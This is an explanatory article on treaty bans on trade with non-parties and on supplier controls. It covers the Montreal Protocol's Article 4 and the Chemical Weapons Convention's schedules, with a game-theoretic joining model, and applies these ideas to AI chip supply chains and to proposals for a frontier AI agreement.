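# Trade restrictions on non-parties and supplier controls as substitutes for universal participation

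## Why treaties restrict trade with states that stay outside

Trade restrictions on non-parties are treaty rules that require parties (member states) to limit or stop trade in certain goods with states that have not joined. Under supplier controls, those who make or sell a good decide who may have it and on what conditions. Governments use both because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it, so an agreement that needs wide participation has to affect outsiders in some other way. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer all restrict trade with non-parties, and exporters of nuclear equipment attach conditions to what they sell. Both devices now appear in proposals for an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, because the chips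 behind those systems come from a few firms in a few countries.

### The holdout problem

When states agree to give up an activity that profits each of them but harms them all, each state gains from the others' restraint whether or not it restrains itself. Each would therefore rather stay outside the agreement and benefit without giving anything up, which economists call free riding. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) gives an example from before the climate treaties. After a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but none did. Each would have paid the whole cost of its own cuts and received only a small share of the benefit.

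When only some states restrict an activity, there is also a risk of leakage, in which producers elsewhere gain a cost advantage and the activity moves to them. Fear of leakage can weaken an agreement even before any production moves. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Barrett notes, Canada and Japan worried about losing industry and insisted on easier accounting rules as a condition of joining.

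A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement whose aims its conduct could defeat. How much harm one holdout does depends on whether the danger builds up from many sources or can come from just one. Greenhouse gases accumulate from every source, so a holdout with 2 per cent of emissions reduces what the others hoped to achieve by roughly 2 per cent. But a single holdout could defeat an agreement on a technology that can cause a catastrophe from one site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. If one outsider builds it anyway, the restraint of all the others has achieved a delay and perhaps nothing more. The temptation to build it may also grow as more states join, since the last state still developing the technology has no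 rivals left. However, only states with the means to build it pose this risk. Dozens of small states without advanced chips could stay outside an AI agreement and do little harm, unless someone put a large data centre in one of them.

### What a trade restriction can do

Restricting trade with states outside a treaty can deny them the means to carry on the activity it controls, give them an incentive to join, and stop industry from moving to them. One clause may do all three, but each requires different conditions.

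Denying goods to a state outside a treaty limits what it can do, even if it never changes its mind about joining. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a regime in which members presume against any transfer of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside it. Such a restriction works only if those states have no other seller and cannot soon make the goods themselves.

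A treaty can restrict trade to pressure outside states into joining, and the restricted goods need not be connected with the dangerous activity. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on imports from all non-members. Barrett observes that such a restriction can be blunt because its purpose is to coerce; ideally, the threat is enough and nobody has to impose the restriction.

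Treaty members close their markets to goods made in non-parties so that industry does not move there. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* credits the Montreal Protocol's trade bans with preventing such moves, because a manufacturer that relocated to a non-party could no longer sell to parties. But stopping leakage does not end free riding. A border tax that exactly offset foreign producers' cost advantage would keep factories at home, but a country outside the treaty would still enjoy a cleaner atmosphere at others' expense.

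Denying supply to non-parties and offering it as a reward for joining can undermine each other. If supply is the reward, a state can join, acquire the capacity and leave. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises this concern about a party that builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. But a state that expects a long embargo has a strong reason to develop its own supply, which makes the offer of access less valuable to it.

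### Treaty bans and suppliers' groups

Under a treaty's trade ban, the parties owe one another a duty not to trade with non-parties, usually in either direction. A non-party can avoid the ban by joining or, under some treaties, by acting as if it had joined. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (De Anzizu, 2023) describes several versions of this exception. The Basel Convention lets a party trade waste with a non-party under a separate agreement of equal environmental standard. CITES lets parties accept a non-party's export papers if these match the treaty's own. Wildlife traders soon began routing prohibited goods through non-parties to make them look legal, so the parties began accepting such papers only from states that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific bodies were responsible for them.

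In a suppliers' group, the governments of producing countries agree on terms of sale, and buyers must accept those terms or go without. Buyers don't have to join anything, and they have no vote on the terms. The standard example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asks most buyers to open their nuclear facilities to inspection. A treaty's ban on trade with outsiders becomes more effective as its members make up more of the world market. A suppliers' group can be very small as long as it includes every capable producer, but a single new producer outside the group can make its controls ineffective.

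### The decision to join

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a small model to describe the choice facing an outsider. In a version with round numbers, there are ten equal states. Trade aside, joining the agreement leaves a state 3 units worse off, even after counting the benefit it gets from its own restraint. Trade with each of the other states is worth 1 unit. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders.

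If k other states have already joined, a state that joins trades with those k members and pays the cost, so it gets k − 3. A state that stays out trades with the remaining outsiders and gets 9 − k. A state benefits from other states' restraint whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect the comparison.

| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
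| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

The state gains by joining if seven or more others are in, stays out if five or fewer are, and is indifferent at six. For N equal states, a joining cost c and trade worth t per partner, the tipping point is (N − 1)/2 + c/(2t), which here is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. If the cost were more than 9, the value of all the trade at stake, no state would join, however many others had.

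Full membership and no membership are both stable. A state that left when all the others were members would lose trade worth 9 to save a cost of 3, while a state that joined alone would lose all its trade and also bear the cost. No partial membership is stable. With six members, for instance, each trades with only five others and would do better to leave. Full membership may be much better than none. If each member's restraint is worth 2 to every other state, each state ends up with 24 when all ten are members (18 from the restraint of others and 9 from trade, less 3), compared with 9 when none are.

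States may still fail to reach the tipping point. It always lies above half the number of other states, so a government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out. The usual remedy is a minimum participation clause, which delays both the obligations and the ban until enough states have ratified, in this example seven. A state then loses nothing by signing early, and once the seventh has signed, the remaining three want to follow. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions together with such a clause can sustain full cooperation, and that no trade is restricted in equilibrium. Tanker standards spread in a similar way. Coastal states in the MARPOL agreement on pollution from ships had reason to keep non-complying tankers out of their ports, so such tankers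 became less useful with every new member. Over 99 per cent of oil now travels in tankers that meet the agreed specification, according to *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*.

Barrett and Dannenberg also ran the game with students in Germany, in groups of five. When trade was worth 1 per partner and any single player could impose the linked game on the group, all 20 groups played it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the linked game needed four votes out of five and bound those who had voted for it, three-quarters of the groups played it and succeeded, though the binding rule itself guaranteed part of that success. Raising the value of trade also helped. When trade was worth 3 per partner and any single player could impose the linked game, 15 of the 19 groups that played it coordinated well.

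The model's results depend heavily on its states all being the same size. Suppose instead that one of the ten is a large economy, so that trade with it is worth 6 to each of the others, a little over two-fifths of their total trade, while trade among the nine small states is still worth 1 per partner. The large state refuses to join. Even with eight small states in, the ninth gets 8 − 3 = 5 by joining them and 6 by staying out and trading with the large state. All nine face the same choice, so no coalition without the large state holds together. If the large state joins, a small state gains by joining once three other small states are in. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) found similarly mixed results with a fuller model of two unequal groups of countries. Depending on how unequal the groups were, an embargo on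 free riders could stabilise an agreement, or be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

The fixed joining cost is probably the assumption that fits AI least well. If each new member raised the reward for staying outside by 1, because the outsider had one fewer rival, staying out would be worth 9 however many states had joined. Joining would never be worth more than 6, so the ban would not lead any state to join.

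### When the threat is credible

The argument so far assumes that members enforce the ban automatically, but in practice each must prefer enforcing it to trading. In the ten-state example, a member gives up trade worth 1 for every outsider it refuses to deal with. It will do so willingly if this spares it leakage or danger worth more than 1. If the benefit is smaller, it has a reason to cheat, and an outsider that can see this will discount the threat. With the large state outside, the sacrifice rises to 6.

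Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions was credible because the restrictions would have prevented leakage, which gave parties their own interest in imposing them. He contrasts this with a penalty under Kyoto that would have suspended a non-complying state from trading emission permits. Excluding a large seller would have raised the price of permits for every buyer, so buyers might well have refused to go along. Harsher punishments are generally less credible because they tend to harm the punisher more, and retaliation adds to that harm. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate against his club, but Barrett and Dannenberg don't find such a promise credible. Once outsiders can answer tariffs with tariffs, the tipping point rises or disappears.

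### Who holds the AI chip supply chain

One to three firms control most stages of the supply chain for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI systems. Nvidia, in the United States, supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators, according to analysts' estimates collected by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists AMD, Google and Amazon as the other large designers. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast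 memory stacked beside the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, took 50 and 33 per cent of revenue and the American firm Micron took 18 per cent, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The chips end up in data centres, where Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute (the processing capacity for training and running AI) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China has its own smaller supply chain, which includes the chip designer Huawei and the fabricator SMIC.

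Four governments, those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, therefore have jurisdiction over the leading firms at every stage, so a policy of denial could start with very few members. Credibility looks harder to secure than it was for ozone. A ban on imports protects members' own producers, but a ban on selling chips deprives Nvidia, ASML and the memory makers of customers, so the governments enforcing it would have to value the denial above the sales. A large state outside the agreement can also retaliate by restricting other exports. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require, and Akimitsu recounts that it put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter, but manufacturers cannot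 make those chips without it.

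## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams and to clean circuit boards, and halons, used to put out fires. Article 4 of the Protocol bans trade in these chemicals with states that have not joined. Every state has now joined, which makes the Protocol an obvious case for studying whether a trade ban can bring in holdouts. The ban's effect is hard to isolate, however, because the parties also gave poorer countries money and extra time, and substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheaper than almost anyone had expected.

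### What Article 4 prohibits

Paragraph 1 requires each party to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties. For the main CFCs and the halons, the ban took effect on 1 January 1990, a year after the Protocol came into force. The parties added an import ban for each group of chemicals they later brought under control, and the current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, contains seven. The ban on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage than CFCs and replaced them in many uses, dates from 2004.

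Paragraph 2, which covers exports, became much stricter after 1987. The original version, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, stopped only developing-country parties from exporting to non-parties, starting in January 1993. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that rich exporters instead faced a change in accounting. The Protocol caps each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 to a non-party would have recorded consumption of 80 tonnes under the old rule and 110 under the new one. Those exports would have used up part of the allowance its own industries needed, giving it a reason to press its customers to join. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in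 1992 then banned exports to non-parties outright.

The import ban hurts non-parties that want to export the chemicals they make, while the export ban hurts those that depend on imports. Staying out could mean a harsher phase-out than joining for an importing country, because it would lose its supply on a fixed date, whereas a party could reduce its use over many years.

Paragraph 3 deals with products that contain the chemicals. Without it, a factory in a non-party could have filled refrigerators with CFCs and sold the refrigerators to parties. The parties drew up a list, Annex D, which took effect in May 1992 and covered six categories:

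- vehicle air conditioners
- refrigerators, other air conditioners and heat pumps
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers

A party that objected to the list did not have to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties. The others had a year to do so. The parties did not draw up such lists for the next two groups of chemicals they added. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start, and the main producing countries had joined by then.

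Paragraph 4 required the parties to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, a very wide range of products that included electronics and flash-frozen food. The Protocol's panel of technical and economic experts studied the idea in 1993. Laboratories could have found traces in some goods, at great expense, but CFCs used as a solvent on electronics left none. The panel concluded that the cost of detection would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties dropped the idea that year, although the option remains in the text.

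The rules on technology are weaker. Under paragraph 5, parties need only discourage exports of technology for making and using the chemicals. Paragraph 6 bars them from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals, and paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives. A non-party with enough money could therefore still buy a CFC plant if the seller's government did no more than discourage the sale, which is a serious gap if the aim is to deny non-parties the technology.

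### The exemption for states that comply

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the control measures and has submitted data to show this. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself, so it has to ban trade with the remaining non-parties, and parties cannot supply them through it.

Colombia is the standard example. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* applied the exemption to Colombia from 1 January 1993, when the export ban on the main CFCs and halons began, until the Protocol and its London Amendment took effect there. Colombia was already meeting the controls and had submitted its data, so it could keep trading while it finished joining. At the same meeting, the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* (1992), on how the paragraph would apply to other non-parties.

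Claims to the exemption received real scrutiny. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the ten-member committee in charge of compliance had considered data from 22 states by the end of 1995 and had accepted the data of 13. The ban had secured the restraint and reporting that the treaty needed from those 13, whether or not they ever ratified. Linking the ban to conduct also makes it easier to defend under world trade law.

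### The price of refusing an amendment

The parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals the Protocol already covers through an adjustment, which binds every party six months after its adoption. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Without some penalty, a state could accept the controls on CFCs and ignore those on chemicals added later.

Paragraph 9 creates the penalty by defining "non-party" separately for each substance. A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has been a party to the Protocol from the start. By the OECD's count in 1997, 163 states had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. Ninety-one parties to the Protocol were therefore non-parties for the chemicals that the Copenhagen Amendment had added.

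How much the trade ban harms a non-party depends on the chemical. The only Copenhagen chemicals then under a trade ban were hydrobromofluorocarbons, for which developing countries had no identified use, so a state that refused the amendment lost almost nothing. Refrigeration, however, depended on HCFCs, and when the Beijing Amendment of 1999 brought them under the ban, states that had been slow to ratify needed exemptions to keep trading. The Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions under paragraph 8 for Belgium, Poland and Portugal, then Tajikistan, and later a group of seven that included Kenya, Ecuador and Bahrain.

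The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Most of it came into force on 1 January 2019, but the ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts only on 1 January 2033. That date was conditional on at least 70 parties having ratified, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). By November 2026, 176 of 198 had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The clause resembles the minimum participation clauses that economists recommend for trade bans, but adds a long warning period. Even the United States stood to gain by ratifying. The National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* lists avoiding the future trade ban among the important legal consequences.

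### What the negotiators wanted

Duncan Brack, whose 1996 study the OECD drew on, found that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of Article 4. Some thought its main aim was to get as many states as possible to join. Others thought the controls were mainly meant to stop industry from moving to non-parties, and that wider membership was a side effect.

The text gives some support to each view. The bans on importing the chemicals and products containing them suit the aim of stopping migration. The export ban does little against migration, because a relocated CFC producer doesn't need to import CFCs, but it puts heavy pressure on countries that depend on imports to join. Paragraph 8 fits the migration view better, because a government that cared mainly about membership would be unlikely to let states escape the ban without joining.

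The ban seems to have succeeded if its aim was to stop companies from moving CFC plants to escape the controls. The OECD found very few documented cases of such moves, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because so many countries had joined the protocol by then that companies had few places to go.

### How membership grew

Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties met in London in June 1990, although they already had the promise of a longer deadline and the import ban was in force. Membership rose quickly after London. By 1997 only 24 states had not joined. They had about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, the Protocol achieved universal ratification in 2009, and its first four amendments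 did in 2014.

| Agreement | Ratifications in 1997 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 163 | Universal in 2009 |
| London Amendment (1990) | 116 | Universal in 2014 |
| Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | 72 | Universal in 2014 |
| Kigali Amendment (2016) | – | 176 of 198 in November 2026 |

The timing of the surge in membership suggests that the trade ban alone didn't cause it. The ban was in the text from 1987, but the surge came only after the London meeting, where the parties agreed to pay developing countries' costs. The parties also strengthened the export ban and added chemicals to the controlled list at that meeting, so the timing doesn't show that the funding caused it either.

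South Korea is the best documented case of a state that joined because of trade, and the OECD's account of it draws largely on Brack's work. Korean plants supplied 36 per cent of the country's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected conversion to cost far more than it would receive in aid. But its electronics industry had exported goods worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and Article 4 threatened the industry's access to the American and European markets, so Korea joined in 1992.

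Korea apparently joined because of the threat to close its export markets. A threat to its supply of CFCs could not have had that effect for long. Yet much of the threat to exports could not have been carried out in practice. Electronics cleaned with CFCs do not contain any, so most of these exports would have come under paragraph 4, the option that the parties abandoned as unworkable in 1993, a year after Korea joined. Korea could not know this in advance, and a firm planning a factory had to allow for the chance that the parties would go ahead. A threat can work while outsiders are unsure whether it can be carried out, but a state that joined after 1993 would have had less reason to worry.

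Korea had other reasons to join. The OECD lists public concern about the ozone layer, financial help, technical cooperation, the longer deadline for developing countries, pressure from exporters and clear signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning the chemicals. It says that many commentators credit the ban with bringing in several countries, but it describes only Korea's decision in detail.

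### Money, time and substitutes

India and China had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people and a fast-growing demand for refrigerators. Both made clear they would join only if they received adequate money. The parties responded in London by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra money a developing country spends to comply. They set the first three-year budget at $160 million and added $80 million to cover India and China.

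The Fund gave developing countries more power than aid bodies usually do. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest, and if they cannot agree, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of each group. The parties could also threaten to withhold funding from countries that did not comply. Victor describes how Mauritania persistently failed to report its baseline consumption. When the compliance committee recommended ending its status as a developing country under the Protocol, which would also have ended its funding, Mauritania sent the figures within days.

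The OECD judges that the Fund brought in India and China, and that the ban then made joining the best course for practically every other country. This is the tipping-point argument from the joining model, with the Fund's payments bringing in the members needed to reach that point. It implies that the ban worked well on small and medium-sized trading states but was not enough to bring in India and China. Both had large home markets, and if they had stayed out, other non-parties could have traded with them.

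Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person also got ten more years to comply. They did not have to freeze consumption of the main CFCs until 1999 or end it until 2010, while rich countries had to stop by the end of 1995. The delay lowered the cost of joining, but it also let consumption grow. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, calls the grace period a cause of instability. This is plausible, because a country that has built new factories during the delay has more to lose when the limits take effect. The same paper argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over payments and did not exploit it. If so, universal membership could have required much larger payments.

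Substitutes for CFCs probably mattered at least as much as either inducement, because countries need much less pressure from a trade ban when joining costs little. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years if it had the right incentives. Industry had generally insisted that no affordable replacements existed, but some changes saved money. Texas Instruments redesigned its production to reduce the need to clean circuit boards and saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs, and cheaper hydrocarbon propellants in aerosols saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it raised that figure to 49 per cent.

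The concentration of the industry also helped. In the OECD's table of twenty large users, the United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for almost three-quarters of consumption in 1986. Once these three joined, a non-party lost access to the biggest markets and most of its possible suppliers. Advanced AI chips come from an even smaller group of countries, but nobody has found a cheap substitute that would make them easy to give up.

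### What the statistics can show

Because so many causes were at work, researchers have turned to ratification dates. Each ratification should have hastened the next if the ban worked as in the joining model, or delayed it if free riding dominated. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models this process by having every government decide in each period whether to join, with the net benefit of membership rising over time. In the model, benefits that members provide to one another speed up ratification, while benefits that go to non-members slow it.

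Wagner used ratification dates to estimate which effect prevailed and how strong it was, both for the Montreal Protocol and, for comparison, for Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties. He then ran the model under altered conditions to see which mechanisms could produce the interaction. It is important that the model includes the rising benefit of membership, because substitutes became cheaper every year and governments would have joined one after another even if none of them cared what the others did. Without that trend, the estimates could wrongly show influence between countries. The Fund's effect is harder to separate from such influence because the Fund became available to many countries at about the same time. A rush to join after 1990 could look like countries following one another when each was responding to the same offer.

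Other studies find that trade matters without isolating Article 4. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that countries ratified the Protocol's amendments faster when they were liberalising trade. This is evidence about the reward of better market access, whereas Article 4 is a penalty. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements and finds more amendments among those that restrict economic activity. It suggests a mechanism similar to the Korean case, in which businesses in a non-party see their trade at risk and press their government to join. But governments may put trade restrictions into treaties they already intend to develop further, in which case the restrictions would not be the cause of the amendments.

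The Kigali Amendment offers a partial test of how much a trade ban matters to ratification, because its own ban does not start until 2033. Sixty-five parties had ratified by the time it came into force in 2019, and 169 had done so by the end of October 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). Seven more ratified over the next year. Nearly nine-tenths of the parties therefore accepted the controls at least six years before they could lose any trade by refusing. They may have ratified because they expected the ban, but developing countries also received funding. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that the Multilateral Fund spent $18.7 million in 141 developing countries on preparing for ratification and the new controls. By October 2026, according to the Secretariat, funding for the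 first stage of national HFC plans had reached $174.5 million in 91 countries.

That help may now shrink. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reported that in 2023 the parties gave the Fund just under $1 billion, its largest budget so far. For 2027 to 2029, the expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. Twenty-two parties had still not ratified, among them Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya. If most of them ratify shortly before 2033, with less money on offer than before, that will be better evidence that the trade ban works than anything from the 1990s.

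### Smuggling

Illegal trade in CFCs grew as the legal trade shrank. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s, nearly three times India's consumption in 1994. It also cites a remark in *The Economist* that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs to keep them running, and smuggled CFCs cost less than the alternatives.

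The Protocol's exceptions helped smugglers disguise illegal CFCs as legal ones. Developing countries could still make CFCs, and rich countries could still make some for export to them. Recycled CFCs did not count towards any country's limit and were chemically identical to new ones. A trader could therefore label new CFCs as recycled, or declare a cargo to be passing through a country and then sell it there. Victor notes that American customs officers found import papers that falsely described new chemicals as recycled. Article 4 did little to prevent this because smugglers were exploiting lawful trade between parties.

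In 1997 the parties agreed to require a licence for every import and export of the controlled chemicals. They also barred any party still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it, except for destruction. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. They were also reluctant to restrict trade with Russia, a large producer that was in breach of its limits in 1996. They recommended international aid to help Russia close production and took note of the export controls it had imposed on itself.

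Customs records still don't reliably show what countries produce and release. The emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, that countries report persistently differ from the amounts scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. In November 2026 the parties discussed this gap, asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. At the same meeting they considered proposals to improve licensing and combat illegal trade but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, could not agree, even on additional tools for voluntary use.

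## The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on chemical transfers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Like the Montreal Protocol, it restricts trade with non-parties. Industry could eventually do without CFCs, but it still needs many chemicals that can also be used in weapons, so the convention bans trade with non-parties only in chemicals with few commercial uses. Exporters can sell the others to non-parties if the buyer's government makes certain promises. In August 2025 the convention had 193 parties, and four states were not parties.

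### The three schedules

The convention sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much of them industry uses. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

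| Schedule | A chemical with lawful uses | Exports to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with uses in medical testing | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, a textile-dyeing chemical and a precursor of mustard gas | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics and a poison gas of the First World War | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Even parties may trade Schedule 1 chemicals with one another only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. No state may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total or pass on any it receives. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, but they can report medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin on the day.

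The ban on Schedule 2 trade applies to imports as well as exports, so a non-party loses both suppliers and customers. The ban began three years after the convention came into force, and until then exporters needed only an end-use certificate. In May 2000, less than three weeks after the ban took effect, the parties exempted dilute mixtures and consumer goods. The American version of the exemption covers mixtures with no more than 1 per cent of a Schedule 2 toxic chemical or 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 precursor. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor, so a company could send a non-party a 200-kilogram drum of dye containing 16 kilograms of it, but not one containing 24 kilograms.

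These exemptions spare customs officers a great deal of work, but they also remove much of the pressure on non-parties to join. A country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can keep selling textiles, plastics and cosmetics worldwide, so it need not fear for its exports of finished goods as South Korea did under the Montreal Protocol.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, the end-use certificate must state their types, quantities and intended uses, and the end users' names and addresses. It must also commit the buyer to using them only for purposes the convention allows and not transferring them again. This safeguard is weak because OPCW inspectors have no right to enter a non-party and check.

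The rules therefore become looser as a chemical's commercial importance grows. This works fairly well for chemicals because the most dangerous ones have almost no market. AI chips would be much harder to classify this way, since the same accelerators are used by ordinary businesses and for the largest training runs.

### How the rules become national law

The convention binds governments, but companies do most of the trading, so each party has to pass its own laws and set penalties. In the United States, eCFR's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* forbids exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to, or importing them from, any destination that is not a party. The regulation exempts mixtures, consumer goods, government agencies and people legally authorised to make a transfer.

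The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, has a matching rule. Under BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, a company needs a licence to export Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party, and BIS will generally refuse it. An exporter of Schedule 3 chemicals must obtain a certificate from the importing country's government and file it with BIS before shipping.

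The rule also applies to American chemicals after they leave the country. Anyone moving Schedule 3 chemicals from one non-party to another needs an American licence, which BIS will generally refuse. Moving them from a party to a non-party requires no American licence on these grounds, because BIS leaves control of these exports to the party's own government. How well that works depends on whether the government has a law covering them and applies it.

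Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do not have complete implementing legislation. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported some legislation by July 2025, but only 130 had laws covering everything the OPCW considers the minimum. On transfers, 136 parties had laws that would let them report fully on trade in Schedule 1 chemicals, 133 on Schedule 2 and 134 on Schedule 3. In 2013 the figures were 103, 98 and 98.

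A law that requires reporting of a sale does not necessarily prohibit it. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) gives the closest measure of the trade ban itself. It counts the parties whose laws prohibit all the transfers that the convention forbids, including exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties without proper assurances. In July 2024, 138 parties had these prohibitions in full, 12 had them in part, and the other 43 had reported none. China, India and Germany reported a complete set of laws, while Afghanistan, the Bahamas, Chad and Haiti had only named a national authority.

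These figures come from the governments themselves, and some may be out of date. Of the 27 parties that had reported no legislation by July 2025, only nine answered that year's request for an update. National laws are also slow to cover newly listed chemicals. The parties added several chemicals to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020, but five years later only 82 parties were known to have brought the change into force nationally.

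The parties without laws mostly have small chemical industries, so they are unlikely to be a non-party's main supplier. They are more likely to be useful to a trader buying from a large producer to resell. The OPCW might not notice the resale, because exporters' and importers' declarations often fail to match for innocent reasons. Rautenbach and Kumar mention clerical errors, goods that leave in December and arrive in January, and mixtures that two countries count differently. The parties did not agree on what "import" and "export" meant for these declarations until 2008, and the definitions they adopted leave out goods in transit.

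### The Senate vote of 1997

The United States nearly became subject to the ban. It had helped negotiate the convention and signed it in January 1993, but by early 1997 the Senate had still not approved it. If the country had not joined, its companies could not have traded Schedule 2 chemicals with any party from April 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, lobbied for ratification. It estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk, roughly 1 per cent of American chemical exports.

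Opponents, led by Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the most dangerous states would cheat or refuse to join and that foreign inspectors would learn companies' trade secrets. The trade argument helped answer the second objection because the industry facing inspection was asking for the treaty. On 24 April, five days before the convention came into force, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

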